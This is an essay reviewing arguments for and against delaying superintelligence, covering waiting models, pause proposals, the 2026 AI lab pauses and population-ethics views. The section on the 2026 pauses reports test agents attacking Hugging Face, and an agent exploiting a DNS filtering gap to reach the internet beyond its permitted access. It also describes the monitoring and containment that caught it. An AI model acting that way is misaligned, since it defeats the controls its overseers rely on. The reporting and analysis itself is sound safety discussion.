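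None of them had measurements, and slowing economic growth is a crude way to delay AI anyway. Other readers pointed out that a slower economy might slow safety research just as much, and that a new cold war could slow growth while speeding up military research. A delay that holds back AI while safety research continues would avoid this problem.

### A model of waiting

Binder modeled this kind of delay in 2021. In the model, people try to maximize the chance that humanity reaches a safe future, and nothing else counts. They reach it only if they survive the wait and then the transition to superintelligence. If h is the background hazard of extinction per year and q is the transition risk after t years, the chance of success is

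P(t) = e^(−ht)(1 − q).

Waiting helps as long as research improves the chance of a safe transition faster, in proportion, than the background hazard reduces the chance of surviving. If research lowers q at a constant rate r, the best time to launch is when

q = h/(h + r).

Suppose that the transition risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, so that r is 0.105, and that the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. People should then launch when the risk has fallen to 0.001/0.106, or about 0.9 percent, which takes

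ln(0.20/0.0094)/0.105 ≈ 29 years.

Launching at once would have an 80 percent chance of success. After a 29-year delay, humanity would have a 97.1 percent chance of still existing and, if it did, a 99.1 percent chance of a safe transition, so the overall chance of success would be about 96 percent.

With the same risk and the same rate of research, Bostrom's model for people now alive gave a best wait of eight months. The two formulas are almost identical, and nearly all the difference in the results comes from the hazard. Binder counts only extinction, at 0.1 percent a year, while Bostrom counts every death, at 2.5 percent. At Bostrom's death rate, about half the people now alive would die during a wait of 29 years, and Binder's model does not count those deaths. The table shows how the best wait in Binder's model changes with the hazard.

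| Background hazard per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 73 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 51 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 8 years |
| 1 in 40 | 19% | 5 months |

Delay can be worthwhile even if safety research progresses slowly. With a starting risk of 20 percent and a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting makes success more likely if research removes more than about 0.4 percent of the remaining risk each year. If it removes 1 percent a year, the best wait is 79 years. But if research doesn't reduce the risk at all, people should launch immediately however dangerous the machine is, because a constant hazard would eventually kill everyone anyway.

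In the model, one decision-maker controls the launch. Suppose instead that a careless rival has a 5 percent chance each year of launching first, and that its launch would carry a 50 percent risk of extinction. The careful developer should then launch when its own risk falls to about 17 percent, which shortens the best wait from 29 years to about 21 months. A treaty that stopped the rival would make the long wait worthwhile again.

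Binder also worried about governments that care mainly about their own survival. A government that sees a 1 percent chance each year of being destroyed in a war would launch at a risk of 8.7 percent, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 0.9 percent. Publishing a new safety technique could therefore do harm if it made a machine safe enough for that government but not for everyone else. This would be true only if something would have stopped the government from launching without the technique. If the risk was 10 percent and still falling by a tenth each year, the government would have launched anyway about 16 months later.

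### Whether richer societies buy more safety

In Binder's model the rate of safety research is fixed, but a richer society might choose to spend more on it. Bostrom traces this idea to Hall and Jones, who argued in 2007 that extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, while extra years of life remain valuable. Rich societies therefore spend a growing share of their income on health. Jones showed in 2016 that, given the same preference, the best choice can be to restrain growth or to redirect invention toward saving lives.

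In 2020, Aschenbrenner applied this to existential risk and reached a conclusion more favorable to growth. He suggested that humanity is in a time of perils because it can already build technologies that could destroy it but can't yet afford much protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the chance of long-term survival, even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the danger ends once incomes have quadrupled, and that until then the risk of extinction is 0.2 percent a year. At 2 percent growth, this takes 70 years, and the chance of survival is 87 percent. At 3 percent growth, it takes 47 years. Even if faster growth raised the yearly risk to 0.25 percent, the chance of survival would be 89 percent. If it raised the yearly risk above about 0.3 percent, survival would be less likely than at 2 percent growth.

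So the argument depends on how much danger faster growth adds and on whether rich societies buy protection. A society can be rich while its AI companies spend little on safety. The argument also doesn't apply to a danger that comes from launching one particular machine, because launching it sooner doesn't make the launch safer.

In 2024 Jones considered an AI that speeds up growth but carries the same risk of extinction each year it runs. How long people should run it depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as they get richer. Suppose each doubling of income carries a 5 percent risk of extinction, and the first doubling makes life 20 percent better than it is now. If every later doubling improves life by the same amount, people should accept 14 doublings, with a total risk of about 51 percent. If each doubling improves life by only half as much as the one before, they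 should stop after two, with a total risk of about 10 percent.

Jones found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers death rates, since longer life does not lose its value as quickly as extra income does. Houlden extended the model later that year to include growth without AI and the safety progress that a pause or more investment could bring. With those additions, people give up less by pausing and could gain safer AI.

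### The case for a long halt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that countries should enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their proposed treaty has no end date, but that they seem to want superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help people build it safely.

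A long halt makes sense for anyone who is very pessimistic about the risk. If the risk starts at 95 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay in Binder's model is 44 years. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, the best delay is about 234 years. Even for people now alive, Bostrom's basic formula gives a best delay of about 15 years if the risk falls by 10 percent a year.

Pessimism alone doesn't justify a halt, though, because the risk has to fall during it. The engineered geniuses would be there to lower the risk, but they would need perhaps 25 years to grow up and learn the subject. At a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, waiting for them would reduce humanity's chance of survival by about 2.5 percent, which is a small loss if they can solve the problem.

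In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that what researchers can do with extra time depends on the models they already have. He thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because the models of that time could hardly act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares using them to study such dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" for this research, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

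On Yudkowsky's 2013 view, the early years would have been valuable too, because theorists could have used them to take the next steps in sequence. If Amodei is right, a delay before the machines exist achieves much less than the same delay afterward. Bostrom assumes something similar when he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and he wants them to slow down enough to do so.

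Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doubts that this will be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so slowing down for that long probably requires an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

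Another proposal is to have a machine delay the singularity, such as the "AI nanny" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested in 2012. A machine capable of restraining every laboratory in the world would need to be very powerful, so its builders would have to know how to control it before the delay gave them time to learn how.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Supporters of a pause can answer each one to some extent, and the table gives a possible reply.

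| How it could backfire | Possible reply |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, seems pointless, and makes people refuse a later one | Tie it to a measured level of ability instead of a date |
| Bad rules add paperwork but don't reduce the real risks | A plain halt to large training runs needs less paperwork than a safety standard |
| The work moves underground or to less scrupulous developers | Control the chips and data centers too, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose |
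| An exemption for national security moves the work into the military | Allow no exemption |
| Nobody listens, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave warning lose credibility | Any warning of an uncertain danger carries this risk |
| The campaign shows governments how important AI is, and they race harder | They already know, and the United States restricts chip exports to China |
| Countries cheat on an agreement, or accuse each other of cheating | Inspectors can check that the largest data centers are idle |
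| A recession makes people gloomier and more hostile to each other | People can keep using the AI they already have |
| People remain exposed to dangers that better AI could reduce | Include these in the background hazard; safety may still improve faster |
| Enforcement creates a powerful apparatus of control and leads toward tyranny | Whoever controls a superintelligence could have more power still |
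| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | Stop work on those as well |
| Some campaigners become extreme or violent | Governments that act on the danger leave people less reason to despair |
| AI companies close ranks and sideline safety researchers | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both supported slower progress in 2026 |
| A short pause becomes permanent | Set an end date that only a new agreement can extend |

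These replies conflict with one another. A treaty that covers every country, chip and algorithm leaves nowhere to cheat, but it needs the strongest enforcement and is the hardest to end. Bostrom points out that a tightly enforced global ban might last forever, because development could not continue anywhere. A looser ban is easier to end, but the least cooperative countries would keep developing the technology.

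For this reason Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer stops alone and gives up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but leads are now only a few months long. If American and Chinese projects were level, he thinks both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that they had.

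He also explains how a pause could continue without anyone deciding to make it permanent. The people in charge of a launch could postpone it each time the date arrived, like a swimmer who has resolved to go into cold water but keeps waiting another minute. They would be especially likely to do so if they were young and healthy enough to wait. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single international body would have no competitors. Yudkowsky and Soares have less reason to worry about this, because they think a launch that comes too early would kill everyone.

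### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies slowed some of their work. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced a pause on August 18. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack and early signs that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources into safety.

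*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, describes a second pause, which followed an incident on September 20. An agent assigned to find information was not supposed to have open internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers responded three minutes later.

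The incident showed that OpenAI's safeguards in September still had a gap, although the monitoring worked quickly. The agent escaped even though the training already penalized such behavior. OpenAI closed the gap with two separate layers of protection, abandoned that training run, and planned a new one with more measures to keep the model to its task.

During the pause, the company also published guidelines for deciding whether training should continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of every advanced reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error, before continuing it. The company hopes eventually to produce full safety cases, structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but admits they are harder to make rigorous for AI.

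According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the pause ended on October 1. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to test the containment continually, and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds.

OpenAI made some of these improvements within days, but most of them help it contain a model and notice when it misbehaves, and do less to give the model better goals. OpenAI also learned much of this from the incident, while the pause gave it time to respond. That supports Amodei's view that researchers learn most from powerful systems, though it also means they may learn by letting something go wrong.

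*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from the November essay in which Amodei says Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic delayed it as a precaution, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) more securely and to improve its alignment. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A reader of the post added that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from building more capable AI to safety work.

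Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can develop better methods and use them when pretraining begins.

Even a delay of two and a half days may be worthwhile. If safety research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, it removes about 0.07 percent in two and a half days, which would lower a 20 percent risk by about 0.014 percentage points. In a population of eight billion, that would prevent more than a million expected deaths, while about 425,000 people would die during the delay. A total utilitarian would accept a delay of about 180,000 years for the same reduction. But nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk, and at a tenth of that rate, more people now alive would die during the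 delay than it would be expected to save.

Lifland's estimate also measures only how much later dangerous AI arrives. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make the next model safer or harder to steal, that benefit is in addition to the two or three days. In early December the delay was still under way, and Anthropic had not reported what it had achieved.

Lifland expects a larger effect from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. Amodei proposes a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic is voluntarily trying out 14 days. Lifland estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If Anthropic kept to 14 days throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks, respectively. The effect is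 larger because a waiting period applies to every new model and slows the research itself.

Even the longest of these delays is well short of the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and far short of the many years that Lifland thinks are necessary.

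## Which values the argument needs

Two governments could agree on how much a pause reduces the risk of extinction and still disagree about whether to pause, because they value the future differently. But some moral disagreements don't affect the choice between speed and safety. A view that halves the value of every future life halves the losses from both delay and extinction, so it doesn't change how long a delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk. Views that count one of these losses as zero, or as a gain, can change the choice.

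### Whether anyone loses by not being born

A total utilitarian counts it as a loss if a billion people who could have lived happily around another star are never born, even though nobody misses them, because their lives would have added to total wellbeing.

In a passage quoted in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb 2023), the philosopher John Broome gave a reason to deny that people who never exist lose anything. If it is better for a woman to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no "her" for it to be worse for. A person-affecting view adds that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. On that view, leaving galaxies empty is no loss, and the case for speed depends on people now alive.

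That added premise has implausible implications. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, a 2014 post by Nick Beckstead, cites a case from Derek Parfit in which a community uses up its resources. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterward. Conserving the resources would have changed who met whom, so the people who suffer later would never have existed. The community has made nobody worse off, yet hardly anyone thinks it chose well. Parfit's case shows that how well future people live matters, whoever they are, but it doesn't show that having more of them is good. The loss from delay is mostly that fewer people would exist.

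Gottlieb describes a moderate view that gives extra lives some value, though less than the lives of people who already exist. He estimates that the expected number of future people is at least 10¹⁵, assuming a 1 percent chance that humanity lasts another billion years with ten billion people each century. Even if each counted only a thousandth as much as a living person, together they would count more than a hundred times as much as everyone now alive.

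On the *average view*, the best outcome is the one with the highest average wellbeing among everyone who ever lives. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, at an average level of 5, and 10³⁰ future people would live at a level of 10. Extinction would leave the average at 5, while success would raise it to almost exactly 10. A year's delay in a billion-year future would lower the average by less than 10⁻²⁷. Delay therefore makes almost no difference, and reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify waiting for nearly the whole billion years. But if the future people would live at a level of 4, their existence would lower the average, and extinction would be the better outcome on this view.

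*Critical-level views* subtract a fixed amount from the wellbeing of each life before adding them up. If that amount is 4, a life at level 10 counts as 6. The loss from delay and the value of the whole future both shrink by 40 percent, so the exchange rate doesn't change. But a life at level 3 counts as −1, so a future full of such lives would be bad and delaying it would be good. Bostrom assumed only that future lives would be worth living, which he called "a weak assumption", but on a critical-level view the argument needs their wellbeing to exceed the amount subtracted.

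### Futures that contain suffering

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) emphasizes that survival doesn't guarantee a good future. An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything seen on Earth. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimated a roughly 70 percent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents. Settlers might spread wild animals to other planets, where most would die in pain soon after birth. Scientists might repeatedly simulate evolution with creatures that feel pain. Advanced AI might run huge numbers of small programs that work enough like pain in a brain to count as suffering.

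People could also rescue suffering animals on other planets, but nobody has found animals there. Tomasik adds that life on a planet captures only a tiny part of the star's energy. A civilization that used the rest could run far more minds than it would ever rescue, and total suffering would rise unless hardly any of those minds suffered.

His 70 percent estimate doesn't count happiness, so it can't show that the future would be bad overall. Gottlieb points out that a much larger population would almost certainly suffer more in total even if most of its members lived well. Whether such a future is worth having depends on how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering. Gottlieb uses a test from the researcher David Althaus: if a utopia also contained 100 people in extreme suffering, how many happy people would it need before you would be willing to create it?

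Suppose the future will contain 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. Someone who gives suffering five times as much weight values it at 100 − 50 = 50. If the chance of survival is 80 percent, halving the suffering is worth 0.8 × 25 = 20, while raising that chance by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. This person still wants humanity to survive but has much more reason to improve the future than to make survival more likely. Someone who gives suffering 20 times as much weight values the same future at 100 − 200 = −100, and so would consider delay a small gain and extinction a large one.

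Gottlieb gives a reason to expect happiness to grow relative to suffering. People seldom cause suffering for its own sake. Factory farms exist because they are a cheap way to produce meat, and once people can grow equally good meat without animals, they have little reason to keep the farms. Space settlers would have even less reason, since cows would be hard to raise in a colony. This is encouraging only where the painless method is also cheap and convenient. If programs that feel pain are the most efficient way to run a machine, people would make more of them for the same reasons. Gottlieb doesn't think his argument proves that the future will be good on balance.

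Another defense of survival is that people can stop expanding if they learn that expansion does harm. Tomasik doubts that they would. He expects most people who discovered a vast new source of computing power to use it to run more minds, some of which would suffer terribly.

Human expansion might reduce suffering if it displaces aliens who would cause more. In one of Tomasik's examples, humans with humane values would cause half as much suffering as aliens, but there is an even chance that they lose control of the settlement. Expansion then reduces suffering only if the chance that aliens would otherwise take the region is above 75 percent. The estimate that other civilizations would claim at least 84 percent of humanity's resources suggests that expansion might reduce suffering, although both numbers are very uncertain.

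In *The Case Against The Stars*, Peppiatt argues for postponing space settlement. He reasons that people should not begin something irreversible if it carries a real risk of catastrophe that they cannot yet reliably prevent and if they can postpone it without giving up comparable benefits. The last condition depends on how much is lost by waiting. If the expansion of space puts one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year, a century of waiting loses one part in 50 million, so the condition very nearly holds. It fails for people now alive who would die before they could benefit, and for anyone who thinks humanity is likely to destroy itself while it stays on Earth.

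Torres argued in 2018 that settling space would lead to catastrophic conflict because no government could keep the peace among distant colonies. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a government can't function if its messages take more than about three months to arrive, but light takes 4.2 years to reach even the nearest star. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that people should take s-risks into account but calls Torres's picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". It warns that skepticism about settling space could delay or prevent a flourishing future there.

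Tomasik doesn't want to fight the supporters of space settlement, because he thinks stopping them would require extreme measures. He would rather accept their expansion in return for safeguards against suffering. In practice, this policy would change the direction of progress. He thinks the speed of progress matters only when it affects how good the future is.

Tomasik's *Omelas and Space Colonization* illustrates his moral objection by comparing space settlement to Omelas, a city in a story by Ursula Le Guin where everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child. He thinks the comparison understates the problem, because he expects space settlement to involve far more suffering for the happiness it produces.

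### AI that replaces humanity

Most of the calculations so far assign no value to the future if an AI kills everyone. Matthew Barnett argues against this assumption, most fully in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024). Many people think octopuses are conscious, although their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. Barnett argues that if consciousness evolved more than once, it probably isn't rare, and an AI that escaped human control could have it too. He also expects AI to acquire recognizably human ideas of what is valuable, because developers train it largely on human writing.

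He also doesn't expect people to use space as a utilitarian would. Few want to fill the galaxy with happy minds, and many would rather keep nature as it is. He therefore thinks keeping AI aligned with human wishes might make little difference to total happiness in the long run, though it would clearly help the people alive at the time.

In a passage Barnett quotes, Paul Christiano replies to people who think of AIs as humanity's children that AIs might turn out more like corporations, and that an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe would not obviously be worth having. Christiano guessed that the value of what such AIs did for themselves would make up for about a quarter of the loss from failing to align them, but said that more thought might lower this to zero or raise it above 90 percent. Barnett's evidence about consciousness doesn't settle whether such a future would be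 good, because a conscious mind can be miserable. Tomasik expects that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would experiment on sentient creatures and run programs that suffer.

The answer changes how much speed is worth. Let u be the value of the AIs' future as a share of the human one. The risk r that hurrying adds now costs only r(1 − u), and failures that would have happened anyway are worth something too. Hurrying wins if

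c/V > r(1 − u)/[p + (1 − p)u].

The table applies this to a project that adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of replacement. It assumes a billion-year future and a 90 percent chance of success without the project, and leaves out the people the AI would kill.

| Value of the AIs' future | How much sooner settlement must start to justify the risk |
|---|---|
| As bad as the human future is good | 2.5 million years |
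| Nothing | 1.1 million years |
| A quarter of the human future | 810,000 years |
| Half | 530,000 years |
| 99 percent | 10,000 years |
| Equal | Any amount |
| 10 percent better | No sooner at all |

Haste is worthwhile only at the bottom of the table, and some people do place AI there. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and urges people to embrace it. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the appearance of designed minds was one of the universe's great stages, like the formation of stars. He thought people could choose whether to regard these minds as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

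Patel replied that kinship was not enough, since the Nazis were human and nobody would happily hand power to a new generation of them. He wanted people to give AIs good values, as parents do with children, without planning everything the AIs would do. Sutton agreed that people should seek voluntary change, which makes it hard to use his view to justify a launch that most people oppose.

*The people who want AI to replace humanity* quotes Guillaume Verdon, a leader of effective accelerationism, who wrote that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The Nation (2026) quotes an advocate who would sacrifice "all of humanity" if that were the only reliable way to create superior beings. Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* calls such ideas a "new-age religion", and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that they appeal to people because the risks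 of AI are painful to think about. That might explain why these ideas spread, but it doesn't show that they are false.

Forethought proposes a compromise in which people keep the region around Earth and give distant space to AIs that aim to do as much good as possible. The argument is that human civilization will probably fall far short of its best, so the AIs would only have to do better than humanity would. But people would have to choose and build those AIs carefully, which takes time, so the proposal doesn't support a launch that risks releasing an AI with unknown aims.

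Barnett found that only one view, which he called "human species preservationism", clearly justified a long delay for safety. Someone who held it might delay a cure for aging by a century to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though billions would die in the meantime. Barnett rejected this view as favoring one species over others. A person might instead value humanity's particular history and projects, as people want a language or a city to survive, without thinking other minds matter less.

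### Small chances of an enormous benefit

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, accepts that most of the good people do today may come from its effects on later generations. But in GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), he gives Bostrom's argument only limited weight. He sees "no obvious analytical flaw" in it, but objects that it relies on specific predictions about a distant future that rest on little except speculation. He thinks it irrational to let such an argument overwhelm everything else he believes.

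He also doubts that knowing the future could be enormous helps anyone decide what to do. The people who developed the steam engine transformed later centuries while working on immediate problems, and he could think of few great successes by people who had tried to steer the distant future. People also learn what works by making small, reliable improvements. This record is less helpful with extinction, since nobody can learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

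The economist Robin Hanson replied that people could help the future reliably by saving money for it. At 2 percent interest, $1,000 grows to about $1 million in 350 years. Karnofsky doubted that he could write instructions that would still direct the money sensibly after so long.

If the distant future gets only limited weight, reducing the risk of extinction justifies a much shorter delay. If the whole future counts ten times as much as the eight billion people now alive, cutting the risk by one percentage point is equivalent to saving 880 million lives, counting both present and future people. With 62 million deaths a year that a superintelligence might have prevented, this would justify a delay of about 14 years, rather than the millions of years that a total utilitarian would accept.

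Karnofsky's worry resembles *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger asks for a dollar and promises to save a vast number of lives with it. However unlikely this is, the stranger can name a number large enough that paying has a higher expected value than using the dollar for ordinary good. Karnofsky wanted to refuse the stranger but still pay a dollar for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N was. Hanson suggested a way to do both. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so the chance of being one of them should be roughly proportional to 1/N. This reasoning also counts against the idea that people today control the fate of 10³⁰ others.

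Defenders of expected value answer that small chances add up. If a million people each ignore a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million lives, they give up a million lives on average. The risk of extinction may not be small either, since Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century at one in six. A single donor may change that chance by only a tiny amount, but a large government program might change it much more.

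Torres and other critics object on moral grounds that the argument could justify almost any sacrifice of people now alive. If 10¹⁶ future lives are possible on Earth, as Bostrom estimated in 2013, then killing a million people would save as many lives in expectation as it took if it reduced the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. A utilitarian can answer that nobody could know a massacre would have this effect, and that it would be far more likely to start wars and raise the risk of catastrophe. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers such a calculation, but it wouldn't forbid the killing if the numbers were certain.

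A firmer answer is to limit what people may do for the sake of the future. Gottlieb, for example, compares outcomes only after allowing for moral constraints on how people may bring them about. Bostrom noted that whether views combining utilitarian and other principles share his conclusion depends on what they add. A rule against killing probably favors delay, since launching a dangerous machine may kill people, while waiting lets them die of causes that already exist. In an essay on Common Dreams (2021), the philosopher Peter Singer recommends reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now and in the near future, as better protection against pandemics would.

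### Beckstead's principle of scale

In his 2014 post, Beckstead tried to show that the distant future matters enormously without assuming that it is good to create more people. He began with the example of an ordinary conservation program, which seems a hundred times as important in a place where it would affect a hundred times as many future people. His general rule, the *Principle of Scale*, is that, other things being equal, ensuring a better quality of life for N people is N times as good as doing so for one. He worded it to apply even when the improvement changes who those people are.

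If the future will contain an enormous number of people, and people today can affect how well they live, improving those lives matters far more than any short-term benefit. Tomasik commented that this argument should appeal even to people who see no value in creating new lives, including those who care only about reducing suffering. Another reader pointed out that the average view also satisfies the principle, because the principle only compares populations of the same size.

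But the principle doesn't support speed. It doesn't settle whether a larger population is better, so it attaches no value to the people who would have lived if settlement had started earlier. If a delay of a million years left everyone afterward just as well off, the principle would give no reason to avoid it. For the same reason, it doesn't show that preventing extinction is important. It instead supports changing the direction of progress, as Beckstead had already recommended in 2013.

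One reader pointed out that people might accept the principle in ordinary cases for reasons that don't apply to enormous populations, or might accept it only when comparing people who live at the same time. The principle also leaves its supporters more exposed to Pascal's mugging. Beckstead conceded that the principle might fail for populations that large, but still thought that a rule that works well in ordinary cases was the best guide to strange ones.

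### Bargaining between moral theories

Bostrom and Ord proposed a "moral parliament" for people who are unsure which of these views is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it seems to be true, and the person follows the policy the delegates would agree on. In 2014 Wei Dai, who writes on LessWrong, pointed out that the delegates might already have traded away any concern for astronomical waste.

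In his example, Tom is a total utilitarian, and Eve cares mainly about herself and the near future. The universe is equally likely to support about 10¹²⁰ computational operations or a number too large to write out, and neither of them knows which. Tom cares far more about having money in the larger universe, where it could help secure a vastly greater future. They therefore make a deal from which both expect to gain. Tom will give Eve his whole million dollars if the universe turns out to be small, and she will give him $100,000 if it turns out to be large.

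Physicists now think the smaller limit is about right. The total utilitarian delegates in someone's moral parliament would have made the same deal as Tom while the question was open, so they should now have almost no votes. The person would then act mainly for people alive today, or for whatever the other delegates care about, and would accept only a much shorter delay for the sake of safety. This is strange, because 10¹²⁰ operations would still be enough for a vast number of lives.

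Nobody made this deal, so Dai's argument also needs the principle that people should follow the policy they would have chosen before they learned the facts. He knew of no specific argument against applying the principle here, but the result made him more skeptical of the moral parliament. One reader objected that people may be unable to keep such a bargain, because giving up too much comfort for the distant future may leave them less able to work for it. Another thought the universe was probably infinite, in which case the smaller limit is wrong and Eve would be the one who has to give something up.

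Dai returned to the puzzle in 2018 in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*. He accepted that a total utilitarian might reject the deal, and suggested that such a person could instead look for sources of value much greater than anything people could create in this universe.
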